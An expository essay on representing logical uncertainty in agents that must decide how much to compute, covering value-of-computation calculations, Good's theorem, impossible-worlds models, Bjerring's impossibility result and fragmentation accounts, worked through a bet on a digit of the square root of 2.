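# Representing uncertainty about logical facts in agents that plan before computing

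## A decision that turns on a fact the agent has not worked out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a *logical fact*, one that logic, mathematics or the text of a program already settles. For example, the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 follows from the definition of a square root, and a computer can find it almost at once, yet hardly anyone knows it. People and machines act under this sort of ignorance all the time. A chess player moves without having worked out where the position leads, and a program with a deadline returns the best answer it has so far. The standard theory of rational choice handles ignorance about the weather or the next coin toss well, but it has no way to represent ignorance about a digit. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have been trying to develop one since the 1960s.

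Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π and expects most readers to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. The digit is not random, and when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run, so these probabilities describe only the guesser's uncertainty.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, picture the standard theory's agent as Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei may not know which game he is in, but he can hold every candidate game in his head in full, so he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button. His uncertainty is only empirical. Real agents are also uncertain about logical facts, and this becomes a problem when they have to bet.

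### Why every theorem comes out known

The standard theory describes an agent by what it believes and what it wants. A *credence* is the agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A *utility* is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome; in the examples below, one dollar counts as one unit. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence that the action will lead to each. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the example of a $1 bet on a horse, which makes a $1 profit if the horse wins and loses the $1 otherwise. If the agent has credence c that the horse will win, the bet has expected utility c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, so betting is better than not betting exactly when c is above one half.

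Credences are usually defined over a set of *possible worlds*, each a complete and consistent description of how things might be. A claim corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe the matching model of knowledge, which has a set of worlds, a smaller set that the agent considers possible, and a list of the basic sentences true in each world. The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

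If the agent knows A and knows that A implies B, then both hold in every world it considers possible. B therefore holds in all those worlds too, so the agent knows B. The agent also knows every law of logic without having done anything, because laws of logic are true in every world, including the ones it considers possible. An agent that knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows is *logically omniscient*.

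Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, attributes logical omniscience to the requirement that worlds be consistent. If an agent knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference, both hold in all its worlds. If those worlds are consistent, all the theorems hold there too, so the agent knows even those that no mathematician has yet written down.

Probability theory has the same problem, because its laws require credence 1 in every logical truth and forbid more credence in a claim than in anything that follows from it (Pettigrew 2020, *Logical ignorance and logical learning*). Pettigrew's counterexample is a first-year student who fully understands Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), but has yet to fill in its four-row truth table. Surely it is not irrational for the student to be less than certain of the law at the first row and to grow more certain with each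 completed row.

Theorists still have reasons to keep the requirement. In a problem about coin tosses, the logical relations are plain to anyone who understands the set-up, so assuming omniscience does no harm. And according to the Dutch book argument, an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world. Pettigrew, building on the philosopher Ian Hacking, answers that "every possible world" here means every *consistent* world, and the student has not yet ruled out the inconsistent ones.

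The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility, saw the difficulty. In the draft of a 1967 article, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagined "a person required to risk money on a remote digit of π". To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

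I. J. Good, another statistician, later proposed imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and tells you only part of what they know. You can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without violating the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a trick that changes the subject, which seems fair because the bet was on the digit. Moreover, if the accomplice is sure to be right, an omniscient agent can predict what the accomplice knows.

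### The digit case

In Lipman's simple version of Savage's bet, an agent may take either $100 or a box. A blackboard beside the box gives the rule for its contents: $0 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is x, and $200 otherwise, where x stands for some particular digit. Suppose the box in fact holds $200. The usual economic analysis predicts that a rational agent takes the box, because the agent knows the rule. An agent can know the rule without knowing what it yields, but Lipman shows that a model using only consistent worlds cannot represent this difference. The digit is the same in every consistent world, so the box pays $200 in all of them and the model cannot distinguish it from a sure $200.

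Lipman attaches no probabilities to the example. Suppose the agent assigns credence 1/10 to each possible value of the digit, as Yuan's readers do with theirs, and can also compute the digit before it chooses.

| | Digit is x (credence 0.1) | Digit is not x (credence 0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take the box | 0 | 200 | 180 |
| Compute, then choose | 100 | 200 | 190 |

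If the agent doesn't compute, it should take the box, which has an expected value of 0.9 × $200 = $180. If it computes first, it has a 90% chance of taking the box and otherwise takes the $100, for an expected value of 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190. The computation is therefore worth up to $10. The agent should run it if the computer time costs $4, but should take the box without computing if it costs $15. This calculation accounts for the cost of thinking, as Savage wanted.

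The $10 gain from computing depends on p, the agent's credence that the digit is x. When p is below one half, the box is the better choice without computing, and computing adds 100p dollars, which is the chance that the box is empty times the $100 the agent gets by not choosing it. When p is above one half, the sure $100 is the better choice without computing, and computing adds 100(1 − p) dollars. The gain peaks at $50 when p is one half and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A logically omniscient agent always has p = 0 or p = 1, so the computation is worth nothing to it, whatever the stakes.

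### What a computation is worth in general

The same sum works for any computation with a list of possible results. Let e range over the results, a over the available actions and h over the hypotheses that matter to the payoff, and let u(a, h) be the utility of a if h is true. The *value of computation*, before subtracting its cost, is

V = Σₑ Cr(e) · maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h | e) · u(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) · u(a, h)

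Here Cr(h | e) is the credence in h given result e. The first term is the expected utility of choosing after learning the result, and the second is the expected utility of choosing now. Decision theorists call the formula the value of information, and the two uses differ only in where the results come from.

V is never negative. This result is called Good's theorem, after a three-page note Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds closely related results in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book. To prove the theorem, note that Cr(e) times Cr(h | e) is the credence that h and e are both true, so both terms add up the same quantities over all the results. But the first term uses the best action for each result, while the second uses a single action for all of them.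 Ahmed and Salow compare a government that sets the best tax regime for each state with one that has to impose a single regime on the whole country. The first government cannot do worse, because it can always set the second government's regime in every state.

V is above zero only if some result would change the choice. Suppose x is 7, and a quick program reveals only whether the digit is odd or even. If it is even, the box is certainly full. If it is odd, the agent's credence that the box is empty rises from 1/10 to 1/5, and the box is still worth $160 against $100. The agent takes the box either way, so the program is worth nothing to the agent, even though its result is quite informative about the digit.

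The theorem rests on several assumptions, some of which matter especially for computation. The information must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. Getting it must also not change what the agent is betting on. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello, asked to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry. The agent must be certain that it will *conditionalise*, which means adopting Cr(h | e) as its new credence in h after seeing result e. It must also be certain that it will then choose the best action by its new credences. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent with doubts about its own updating can be rationally required to reject free information.

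The results must also form a partition, so that the agent learns exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive answers. Ahmed and Salow describe a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. The viewer can place the hand only to within one position either way, and can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so the viewer bets on "even" and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the viewer bets on "odd" and also loses. Anyone who foresees this should refuse to look. A program that halts and prints one digit avoids this problem, provided the agent can read the output.

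The choice of decision theory also matters. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. In his example, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave a second box, which visibly holds $1,000. The predictor now offers a free look inside the opaque box. An evidential agent declines because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

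Skyrms argues that Good's theorem also holds for an agent that learns by thinking, without observation. His proof needs only that the agent trusts its coming change of mind: given that it will end up with credence r in a claim, its present credence in the claim is r. Its present credence is then the average of the credences it might end with, and the theorem follows. In the digit case, the agent has credence 0.1 that it will end at 1 and 0.9 that it will end at 0, which averages to its starting credence of 0.1. However, if the worlds are consistent, the agent starts at 0 or 1 and must expect to stay there, so the theorem still holds but the computation has zero value. Good's theorem can therefore give computation a positive value only if some other theory already allows the agent to be unsure of logical facts.

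The formula can also miss the value of information that shortens a search. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe a secret number between 1 and 1,000 locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the secret is worth $1,000,000. By the usual calculation, the first 20 digits of the combination are worth nothing, because they leave every candidate for the secret exactly as likely as before. Yet they cut the search from 2⁴⁰ combinations to 2²⁰, which makes a hopeless search manageable. To capture that value, the agent's options have to include the searches it could run, along with how much computation it expects each one to take.

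### Whether a coherent agent should ever calculate

The table above may be a problem for an agent that is short of computing power, because working it out is itself a computation. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz develops this worry and argues that a coherent agent should never calculate expected utilities if calculating uses up anything the agent values.

An agent can go Left or Right, and how well each turns out depends on whether the world is Bright or Dark. It can also choose Calculate, which means working out the expected utilities of Left and Right and then taking the option with the higher one, or Left if they tie. Calculating first makes every outcome a little worse than reaching it directly. The result of the calculation depends only on the agent's credences and utilities, so it is independent of whether the world is Bright or Dark. The expected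 utility of Calculate is therefore a weighted average of those of Left and Right, minus the loss from calculating. Suppose Left is worth 10, Right is worth 6 and calculating lowers utility by 1. If the agent has credence q that the calculation will favour Left, Calculate is worth 10q + 6(1 − q) − 1, which is at most 9, while going Left directly is worth 10.

This argument does not apply to computing the digit, because the result of that computation is not independent of what is in the box. That is how computing reaches $190, which is more than any average of $180 and $100. Schwarz's argument does apply to the earlier step, where the agent works out the $180 and the $190 to decide whether to run the program.

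One of two replies Schwarz considers is that Calculate does not belong on the same list as Left and Right. It is a way of reaching a decision, and should be compared with other ways, such as trusting one's instincts or looking for the option with the best worst case. Calculating would sometimes be the best of these. Schwarz is not convinced by this reply, though he does not rule out that it could be rescued. If an agent had to choose a process before it could choose an act, it would presumably need a process for choosing the process, and so on without end. If the regress can stop somewhere, it is unclear why it could not stop at the first step, with the agent simply going Left. A traveller at a fork in the road also seems able to choose between going left, going right, and sitting down to calculate.

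The other reply appeals to omniscience. If an agent knows its own credences and utilities and how Calculate works, the result follows from what it knows. A coherent agent is therefore already certain of the result and should not spend effort finding out. In Schwarz's view, perfect Bayesian agents never calculate anything. The agent in the original question does not yet know the result, so either it does not know its own credences and utilities, in which case it is unclear how calculating with them would help, or its credences are incoherent, in which case it is no longer obvious that maximising expected utility is the right standard.

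This second reply seems to explain the problem better, but it doesn't solve it. Schwarz concludes that we need a good model of bounded agents before we can say when they should calculate. A reader pointed to Joseph Halpern's models, in which the agent first chooses an algorithm. Schwarz answered that these models seemed to be a version of the first reply, and that they require credences over impossible worlds, which are descriptions that break the laws of logic or arithmetic.

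### Five tests for a representation

A model that only lets an agent be unsure of a digit is of little use to an agent that has to act. The agent may also need to choose a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each thing it might observe or compute. It may need to *commit* to an action or policy, which means fixing it so that later reasoning does not reopen the choice. An agent that must decide how much to compute before it commits needs a representation that meets five requirements.

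1. **Non-extreme credence in unsettled logical facts.** The agent can hold a credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the digit is x, for as long as it has not worked the digit out. Otherwise the box is either a sure $200 or a sure nothing.

2. **Advance credences about what a computation will return and cost.** Halpern and Pass point out that an agent choosing among programs needs beliefs about how long each will run and how good its output will be. Suppose the program has only an even chance of finishing before the offer lapses, whatever the digit is, and the agent takes the box if no answer arrives. The computation is then worth $5 and no longer $10.

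3. **A rule for revising credences afterwards.** Once the program prints a 4, the agent's credence in 4 should go to 1, or near it if the program might have a bug. But other credences have to move as well, such as the one in the claim that the first 10,000 digits add up to an even number. Conditionalising does this job for observations. Demski and Garrabrant expect that an agent smaller than its world will have to make updates that do not fit the standard Bayesian framework.

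4. **A ranking of policies before computing, even when outcomes depend on the policy.** Suppose the host of the game has read the agent's program and leaves the box empty if the program would compute the digit first. Taking the box blind is still worth $180, while computing first now brings $100 at best. A free computation has become a mistake, because the host's response breaks the assumption that looking leaves the bet alone. Demski and Garrabrant list a close relative of this requirement as an open problem under the name *logical updatelessness*: how to combine logical uncertainty with updateless choice, which means choosing the policy that looks best from an earlier state of belief and keeping to it after learning more.

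5. **A representation the agent can afford to use.** A table with one row for every way the first 10,000 digits might run has 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ rows, far more than any computer could store. Shorter representations can be expensive too. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, concede that working out the probability that a program will halt within 10,000 steps is itself a computation, and possibly a costly one. If forecasting the value of a computation takes longer than running it, the agent would do better to run it.

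The standard possible-worlds model fails the first test, and this weakens its results on the next two. It assigns certainty in advance to what a program will print and when the program will stop. Its rule for revising credences works well for coin tosses, but it never revises a credence about a logical fact because those credences are already certainties. The model can still rank policies, but only as an agent that had finished all its computing would rank them. An agent that wanted such credences about digits would also have to compute every digit it might be asked about before it could write the credences down.

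## Worlds where the laws of logic fail

An agent that has not worked out the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 can imagine it having any of ten values, but the standard model has worlds for only the correct one. The most direct repair is to add impossible worlds for the other nine values, which arithmetic rules out but the agent has not yet eliminated.

### From hidden contradictions to bare lists

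The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced the possible-worlds model of knowledge in a 1962 book, and at first defended its logical omniscience, the result that people know everything that follows from what they know. Jago (2006) reconstructs the defence in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. If B follows from what a person knows, someone could show that person a proof of B, and the person could not then defensibly keep saying "I don't know whether B". On this reading, the model describes what people cannot defensibly deny knowing. Jago answers that some people would reject a valid proof, and that some proofs are too long for anyone to read. If a proof counts even when nobody would accept it, the defence shows only that B follows from what the person knows, which was already agreed.

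By 1975 Hintikka had changed course and called omniscience an "obviously mistaken" assumption. The argument of Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, starts from four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.
2. Some agents know a sentence without knowing everything that follows from it.
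3. A sentence is a logical truth if and only if it is true in every logically possible world.
4. Every world that an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the fourth. People trace the consequences of what they know only so far, so they have to allow for options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

Hintikka took his description of worlds where the laws of logic fail from the logician Veikko Rantala, who pictured a world as an urn from which two players draw individuals. To test the sentence "everyone likes someone who likes everyone", one player draws a person, the other draws someone that person likes, and the first player then tries to refute the sentence by drawing someone the second person doesn't like. Suppose the urn holds Ann, who likes herself and Bob, and Bob, who likes only himself. The sentence is false because Bob likes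 nobody who likes Ann. But if Ann disappears from the urn before the third draw, the first player can't draw her to refute the sentence, so it comes out true. An agent that can think only two draws ahead cannot tell this urn from an ordinary world.

Urn models are precise but narrow. They change only what "everyone" and "someone" range over, so every law of propositional logic still holds in them, as Jago points out. The student who has not yet filled in the truth table for Peirce's law would therefore already know it. The number of draws is also a poor measure of skill. If proving one theorem shows that a mathematician can think five draws ahead, then in the model the mathematician knows every consequence that five draws can reveal, including those on unrelated subjects.

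The version now in general use, which Halpern and Pucella credit to a 1982 paper by Rantala, drops the urns. An *impossible-worlds structure* has four parts:

- a set W of ordinary worlds;
- a set W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible, some of which may lie outside W;
- a function π that gives the basic sentences true at each ordinary world;
- a function C that gives each impossible world a list of sentences.

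Ordinary worlds follow the usual truth rules, so "A and B" is true if both parts are, and "not A" is true if A is not. Each impossible world instead has a list of the sentences that are true there, and the list can be any set of sentences. The agent still knows a sentence if it is true at every world in W′. Logic does not change, because a logical truth is still a sentence that is true at every *ordinary* world.

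A single short list is enough to block every form of omniscience that Jago distinguishes. Suppose the agent considers just one world possible, and that world's list contains three sentences: "it is raining", "if it is raining, the match is off", and "Ann is here and Bob is here". The agent does not know that the match is off, so its knowledge is not closed under the implications it knows. It does not know that Ann is here, although it knows the conjunction, and it does not know that it is raining or snowing, although it knows that it is raining. It also does not know that Bob is here and Ann is here, which is logically equivalent to the third sentence, so its knowledge is not closed under equivalence, entailment or valid implication. Nor does it know that it is either snowing or not snowing, so it does not know every logical truth.

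Halpern and Pucella recall that for any finite set of sentences, there is a structure in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, even if they include a contradiction. The result is slightly weaker if W′ must include at least one ordinary world, because everything the agent knows must then be true in that world, and therefore consistent.

### Ten worlds for one digit

The digit case needs ten worlds. Each world's list includes a different value for the digit, denials of the other nine, and the matching contents of the box. If x is 7, the box is empty in the world where the digit is 7 and holds $200 in the rest. One world is ordinary and the other nine are impossible, but the agent cannot tell which one is ordinary.

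Halpern and Pucella add credences by giving each world in W′ a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. With a weight of 0.1 on each world, the agent has credence 0.1 that the digit is 7, which is the sort of credence the first test requires. The box is worth $180, as before.

The model can also represent credences about the computation, which the second test requires. We add "the program will print 4" to the list of the world where the digit is 4, and do the same for the other worlds. We then split each world into two, one where the program finishes before the offer lapses and one where it doesn't, and give each a weight of 0.05. Averaged over all the worlds, planning to run the program is worth $5 more than taking the box blind, as in the previous section. Halpern and Pass use impossible worlds in a similar way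 to let an agent choose among programs.

On the third test, the agent revises its credences by striking out the worlds that disagree with the program's answer and scaling up the weights of those that remain. Halpern and Pucella describe the striking out as a filter, a check that the agent applies to each world and that removes more worlds as the agent spends more effort. They imagine an agent that wonders which of k numbers are prime. It starts with 2ᵏ worlds, one for every combination of answers, and realises that all but one are impossible. With a quick filter, the agent might establish that 3 is prime but could not settle whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is.

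Learning the digit also changes the agent's credence in related claims. Suppose a friend has added up the first 9,999 digits and found an odd total. The sum of the first 10,000 digits is then even only if the 10,000th digit is odd, which it is in five of the ten worlds, so the agent has credence 0.5 that the sum is even. If the program prints 4, only the world where the digit is 4 remains. The sum there is odd, so the credence drops to 0.

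This model is an ordinary probability space with ten cells, in which the program's answers form a partition, so Good's theorem applies. Good's accomplice is no longer needed, because the credences are about the digit itself. But the model works this smoothly only because the modeller wrote the lists carefully, supplying all the arithmetic that the agent uses to get from the digit to the sum. The definition would equally permit a world with "the digit is 4" and "the program will print 9" on its list, or one where an odd number plus 4 is even.

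Halpern and Pucella concede that it is often unclear which impossible worlds to use, and that the literature has said little about how to generate them. They propose describing the worlds by a simple condition and leaving out the details. In the primes example, the description omits how multiplication works in each world, so the agent does not encounter the factors of a number that is prime in that world. The number of worlds also grows tenfold with each additional digit, which brings back the storage problem of the fifth test.

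### When a sure $100 is worth $120

Halpern and Pucella prove that, if a structure may contain any impossible worlds, the only constraint left on the credence in a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. Credences need not obey the laws about negation and conjunction, and equivalent sentences can have different credences. The proof starts with any choice of credences for some sentences, ordered from lowest credence to highest. All of the sentences are true in the first world, whose weight is the lowest credence. The second world leaves out the first sentence, and its weight is the difference between the lowest credence and the next. Each later world leaves out one more sentence and is weighted by the next difference. Any remaining weight goes to a world where none of the sentences is true. Every sentence then has the credence chosen for it.

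For example, suppose we want credence 0.3 that the digit is x and 0.9 that it is not x. We can put a weight of 0.3 on a world with both sentences on its list, 0.6 on a world with only "the digit is not x", and 0.1 on a world with neither. The two credences add up to 1.2. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, in the same order, gives credences of 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.8.

These sums seriously distort expected utility. The table below shows the value of each option if the agent multiplies each payoff by its credence in the sentence the payoff depends on.

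| Option, as the agent describes it | Credences 0.3 and 0.9 | Credences 0.1 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if the digit is x, and $100 if it is not | $120 | $80 |
| $200 if the digit is not x | $180 | $140 |
| $200 for certain, less $200 if the digit is x | $140 | $180 |

The last two rows describe the same box. If the alternative were a guaranteed $160, an agent with either pair of credences would take the box under one description and refuse it under the other.

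Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, raise this problem for incoherent credences in general. A pianist who has to press a key with the left ring finger can describe the act as using the second finger from the left or the fourth from the right, and the two descriptions may have different expected utilities. The same problem arises for evidence. Someone who steps outside on a sunny, windy day may end up with different credences depending on whether the evidence is described as "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny". In the digit case, an agent might respond differently to "the digit is 4" and "the digit is the square of 2". Elga and Rayo insist that a decision theory of this kind has to answer these questions about how to describe acts and evidence, though they do not think the questions are unanswerable.

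One answer is to average over worlds instead of sentences. The weights of the worlds still sum to 1, so a sure $100 is worth $100 again. However, every action now needs a definite payoff in every world, and it is unclear what the box pays in a world where it is both empty and full, or neither. Cozic's *Impossible States at Work* adds impossible worlds to models of choice, and Lipman derives the worlds from the agent's preferences. Excluding the absurd worlds would be simpler, but it is much harder to do than it looks.

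### Bjerring's impossibility result

The philosopher David Lewis wanted a distinction of this sort. In a letter to Graham Priest, a logician known for work on logics that tolerate contradictions, Lewis wrote that he could reason about "subtly impossible situations" and would reject any supposition that led to a blatant impossibility, but that he did not understand how to tell the two apart. Bjerring proves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that, under some natural assumptions, there are no subtly impossible situations.

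Bjerring considers agents of moderate ability, who know everything they can infer from their knowledge by applying one rule of inference once. For such agents, a world is *blatantly impossible* if an explicit contradiction, A and not-A, follows from the sentences true there in at most one step. A world with A, "if A then B" and not-B is blatantly impossible, because one step gives B, which contradicts not-B. The set of sentences A, B, "if A, then if B then C" and not-C is only subtly inconsistent, because reaching the contradiction takes two steps. A model of moderate agents should include subtly impossible worlds, which the agents might fail to rule out, and exclude blatantly impossible ones.

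A world is *complete* if, for every sentence A, either A or not-A is true there. Bjerring shows that if every world is complete, then every impossible world is blatantly impossible. The proof uses the standard fact that a set of sentences is consistent if it obeys two rules.

- For every A, it contains exactly one of A and not-A.
- It contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

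An impossible world has to break one of these rules, and a complete world that breaks one either contains a contradiction or is one step of inference from one. If it breaks the rule about negation, it contains both A and not-A. It can break the rule about "if" in two ways. It may contain "if A then B" and A but lack B. Since it is complete, it then contains not-B, but B follows in one step from the other two sentences. Or it may lack "if A then B" even though it lacks A or contains B. It then contains the denial of "if A then B", from which both A and not-B follow in one step, and it also contains either not-A or B, which contradicts one of them.

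A long computation makes Bjerring's result less surprising. If a world has the wrong 10,000th digit and a record of every carry and subtraction leading up to it, the computation starts correctly and ends wrongly, so some line in the record must contain an error as obvious as 7 + 8 = 16. Bjerring's proof covers only propositional logic, but he expects similar results for stronger logics.

This leaves the modeller with two bad options. If any list of sentences counts as a world, the agent may know that it is sunny and windy without knowing that it is sunny. Requiring worlds to be complete and to respect the simplest inferences rules out all but ordinary worlds, which makes the agent logically omniscient again.

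The word "blatant" may be too strong, because Bjerring counts the steps in the shortest refutation but not the work of finding it. In a computation with millions of lines, the faulty one is obvious only to someone who looks at it. An agent might reasonably treat such a world as possible until it finds that line. But then we have to give up the assumption that the agent knows everything that follows in one step from what it knows, and we need some other account of what makes the agent competent.

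Elga and Rayo give a shorter argument about credences, without mentioning worlds. Suppose a rational agent never has more credence in a sentence than in an obvious consequence of it. Then, in a chain where each sentence obviously entails the next, the agent has at least as much credence in the last sentence as in the first. But people prove theorems that are not obvious through chains of obvious steps. Requiring an agent to respect every obvious entailment therefore requires it to respect many that are far from obvious.

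The argument does not show how large the lapses have to be. An agent whose credence falls from 1 in the first sentence to 0.1 in the last, a thousand steps later, can lose only 0.0009 at each step. Nobody would notice an error of that size in a single bet, but a bookmaker who bet with the agent at every step could exploit the total.

### Worlds with gaps

Bjerring thinks the most promising solution is to allow incomplete worlds. The ten-world model already allows them, since none of its lists includes the carries. But he asks how incomplete a world may be. If a world's list contains only "A and B", a competent agent ought to add "A" and "B" as separate entries. If agents must fill every gap of this kind, Bjerring expects similar problems to return.

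Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, tries to show that such gaps are tolerable. Each world has a list of sentences that are true there and a list of sentences that are false there. A sentence can be on both lists or on neither. The *rank* of a world is the size of the smallest proof that its two lists cannot both be right, and a consistent world has infinite rank. If "it is windy and snowing" is on the true list and "it is snowing" is on the false list, the proof is very short, so the rank is very low. If "it is snowing" is on neither list, the omission does not lower the rank. The agent considers possible only worlds of high enough rank, so it rules out worlds with obvious contradictions but may still consider worlds with obvious omissions.

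Because of these omissions, an agent can know that it is windy and snowing yet not know that it is snowing. Jago accepts this but argues that such failures are always indeterminate, like the borderline of a vague word. A party guest who takes three sweets is not greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but no one can say which sweet makes the guest greedy. Similarly, an agent that is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what it knows, but no one is ever entitled to say which one.

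Jago's formal version gives each agent several candidates for the set of worlds it considers possible. Suppose the agent determinately knows some premises from which A follows trivially. Then none of the agent's worlds has A on its false list. One of the candidate sets leaves out every impossible world where A is not on the true list. The agent knows A relative to that set, so it is never determinate that the agent fails to know A.

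This explains why people are so reluctant to accuse a rational person of missing something trivial, but it is less useful to an agent that has to bet. Jago's account has no credences, but suppose we add some. The agent considers two worlds possible, and "it is windy and snowing" is true in both. "It is snowing" is true in the first, an ordinary world with weight 0.8, but is on neither list in the second, an impossible world with weight 0.2. The agent can pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is snowing. Its credence that it is snowing is 0.8 under its original set of worlds, so it should refuse, but 1 under the candidate set without the impossible world, so it should accept. If nothing determines which set is the agent's own, it is also undetermined whether the agent should take the bet.

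Rank is also difficult for the agent itself to use. To find a world's rank, the agent would have to find the shortest refutation of that world or establish that there is none, and it has not done this reasoning when it decides how much to compute. A theorist who already knows the logical facts can still use ranks to describe the agent from outside.

Another reply defines competence by what an agent does over time. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, blames earlier failures on conflating knowledge with reasoning, and offers a logic in which an agent's knowledge changes as it reasons. Under the name Mattias Skipper, Rasmussen later worked with Bjerring on a version for credences. According to Elga and Rayo, this version constrains how an agent's credences may change over time, instead of requiring them to respect every obvious entailment at each moment. An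 agent can then count as competent without yet knowing a simple consequence, because it would reach that consequence if it took the reasoning step.

This fits the digit case well. It explains how an agent can know the method for extracting square roots without knowing the digit, and it treats reasoning as taking effort, to which one could assign a penalty. But the agent may have to commit before it takes any reasoning steps, and a rule about what its credences would become after reasoning does not stop them from adding up to 1.2 when it commits. To get a sensible choice, we would have to add a requirement on the starting credences, and Elga and Rayo's chain argument limits how demanding that requirement can be.

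### Keeping to ordinary worlds

Some philosophers think impossible worlds are unnecessary. The best-known is Robert Stalnaker, who holds that learning something means ruling out ways the world might have been. In a passage Jago quotes, he writes that reports from a source of information "are not news unless they might have been different". The sentence "the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 7" could have meant something else if people had used its words or numerals differently, even though the digit itself could not have been different. On this *metalinguistic* view, someone unsure of a theorem is unsure whether a sentence is true, because they have not fully worked out what it means.

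The view has an advantage for betting because it uses only ordinary worlds, so the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. A world where the box is empty is possible, and the agent is unsure how the rule on the blackboard connects to the box.

It is less clear that this describes the doubt people actually have. Jago raises this objection to a similar proposal by the logician Max Cresswell, in which words such as "and" and "not" have different meanings in some worlds. First-year students can tell whether someone is using "and" in the standard way, so they can rule out every world where it means something else. The proposal would then imply that they know every tautology, which they do not. The same problem arises with the digit. Someone can fully understand "square root" and "digit" and be sure of each rule for working with numerals. If they are certain of all the rules at once, only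 worlds with the right digit are left.

Stalnaker's other idea is that the person may not use all the rules at once. Lewis, for example, used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never put these beliefs together, because he used different ones on different occasions. On this view, a mind is *fragmented* into several bodies of belief, each consistent.

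Jago grants that this often happens but denies that it explains ignorance of logic in general. Someone trying to derive a theorem from premises written on a single page, for example, can see all the premises, and can even join them into one conjunction and believe that. If the fragments contain only worlds where the sentences have their usual meanings, this person should then believe the theorem too, and proving it should take no work beyond joining the premises.

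Elga and Rayo avoid this objection by combining the two ideas. They represent an agent by a table in which each row pairs a situation with the credences the agent acts on in that situation. One of their examples is a crossword solver who can use her knowledge of how "dreamt" is spelled to write the word, but not to find a six-letter word ending in "mt". The credences in each row form a coherent probability function over ordinary worlds, including worlds where words such as "and" behave oddly. The agent should maximise expected utility using the credences in the row for its present situation.

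Logical competence is now a property of the whole table. When an agent has particular sentences at the front of its mind, the row for that situation must assign probability 1 to "and", "or" and "not" combining those sentences in the standard way. It need not do so for other sentences. The agent therefore respects each simple inference when it attends to the parts, but it need not respect all of them at once, which is enough to avoid the chain argument.

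Even so, the requirement is demanding. Suppose a card player has credence 4/52 that a card is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart, and 1/52 that it is the ace of hearts. The player must then have credence exactly 16/52 that it is an ace or a heart. Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci, admit that a person who is rational by everyday standards might well have a different credence.

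Their account also covers thinking. Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction that simplifies to "it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both sunny and windy", but Watson cannot see this at first. He attends to one small part of the sentence, works out when that part is true, and conditionalises every row of his table on the result. Then he moves on to a larger part. After enough steps, he has credence 0 in the whole sentence and declines the bet.

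According to Elga and Rayo, Watson should choose what to think about at each point by expected utility, as he would make any other choice. If he starts with credence 0.2 that the sentence is true, taking the bet at once is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he expects thinking to settle the matter, he expects to take the bet only when it wins, which is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19. So he should think if doing so costs him less than £4. This is another value-of-computation calculation, and every credence in it comes from a single coherent row.

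Elga and Rayo acknowledge the regress that Schwarz raised, and think that at some point the agent must simply pick an option. They also treat the table as a theorist's description of Watson, which he does not have to consult. An agent that had to use such a table to plan would first need to find out which thoughts are likely to be useful.

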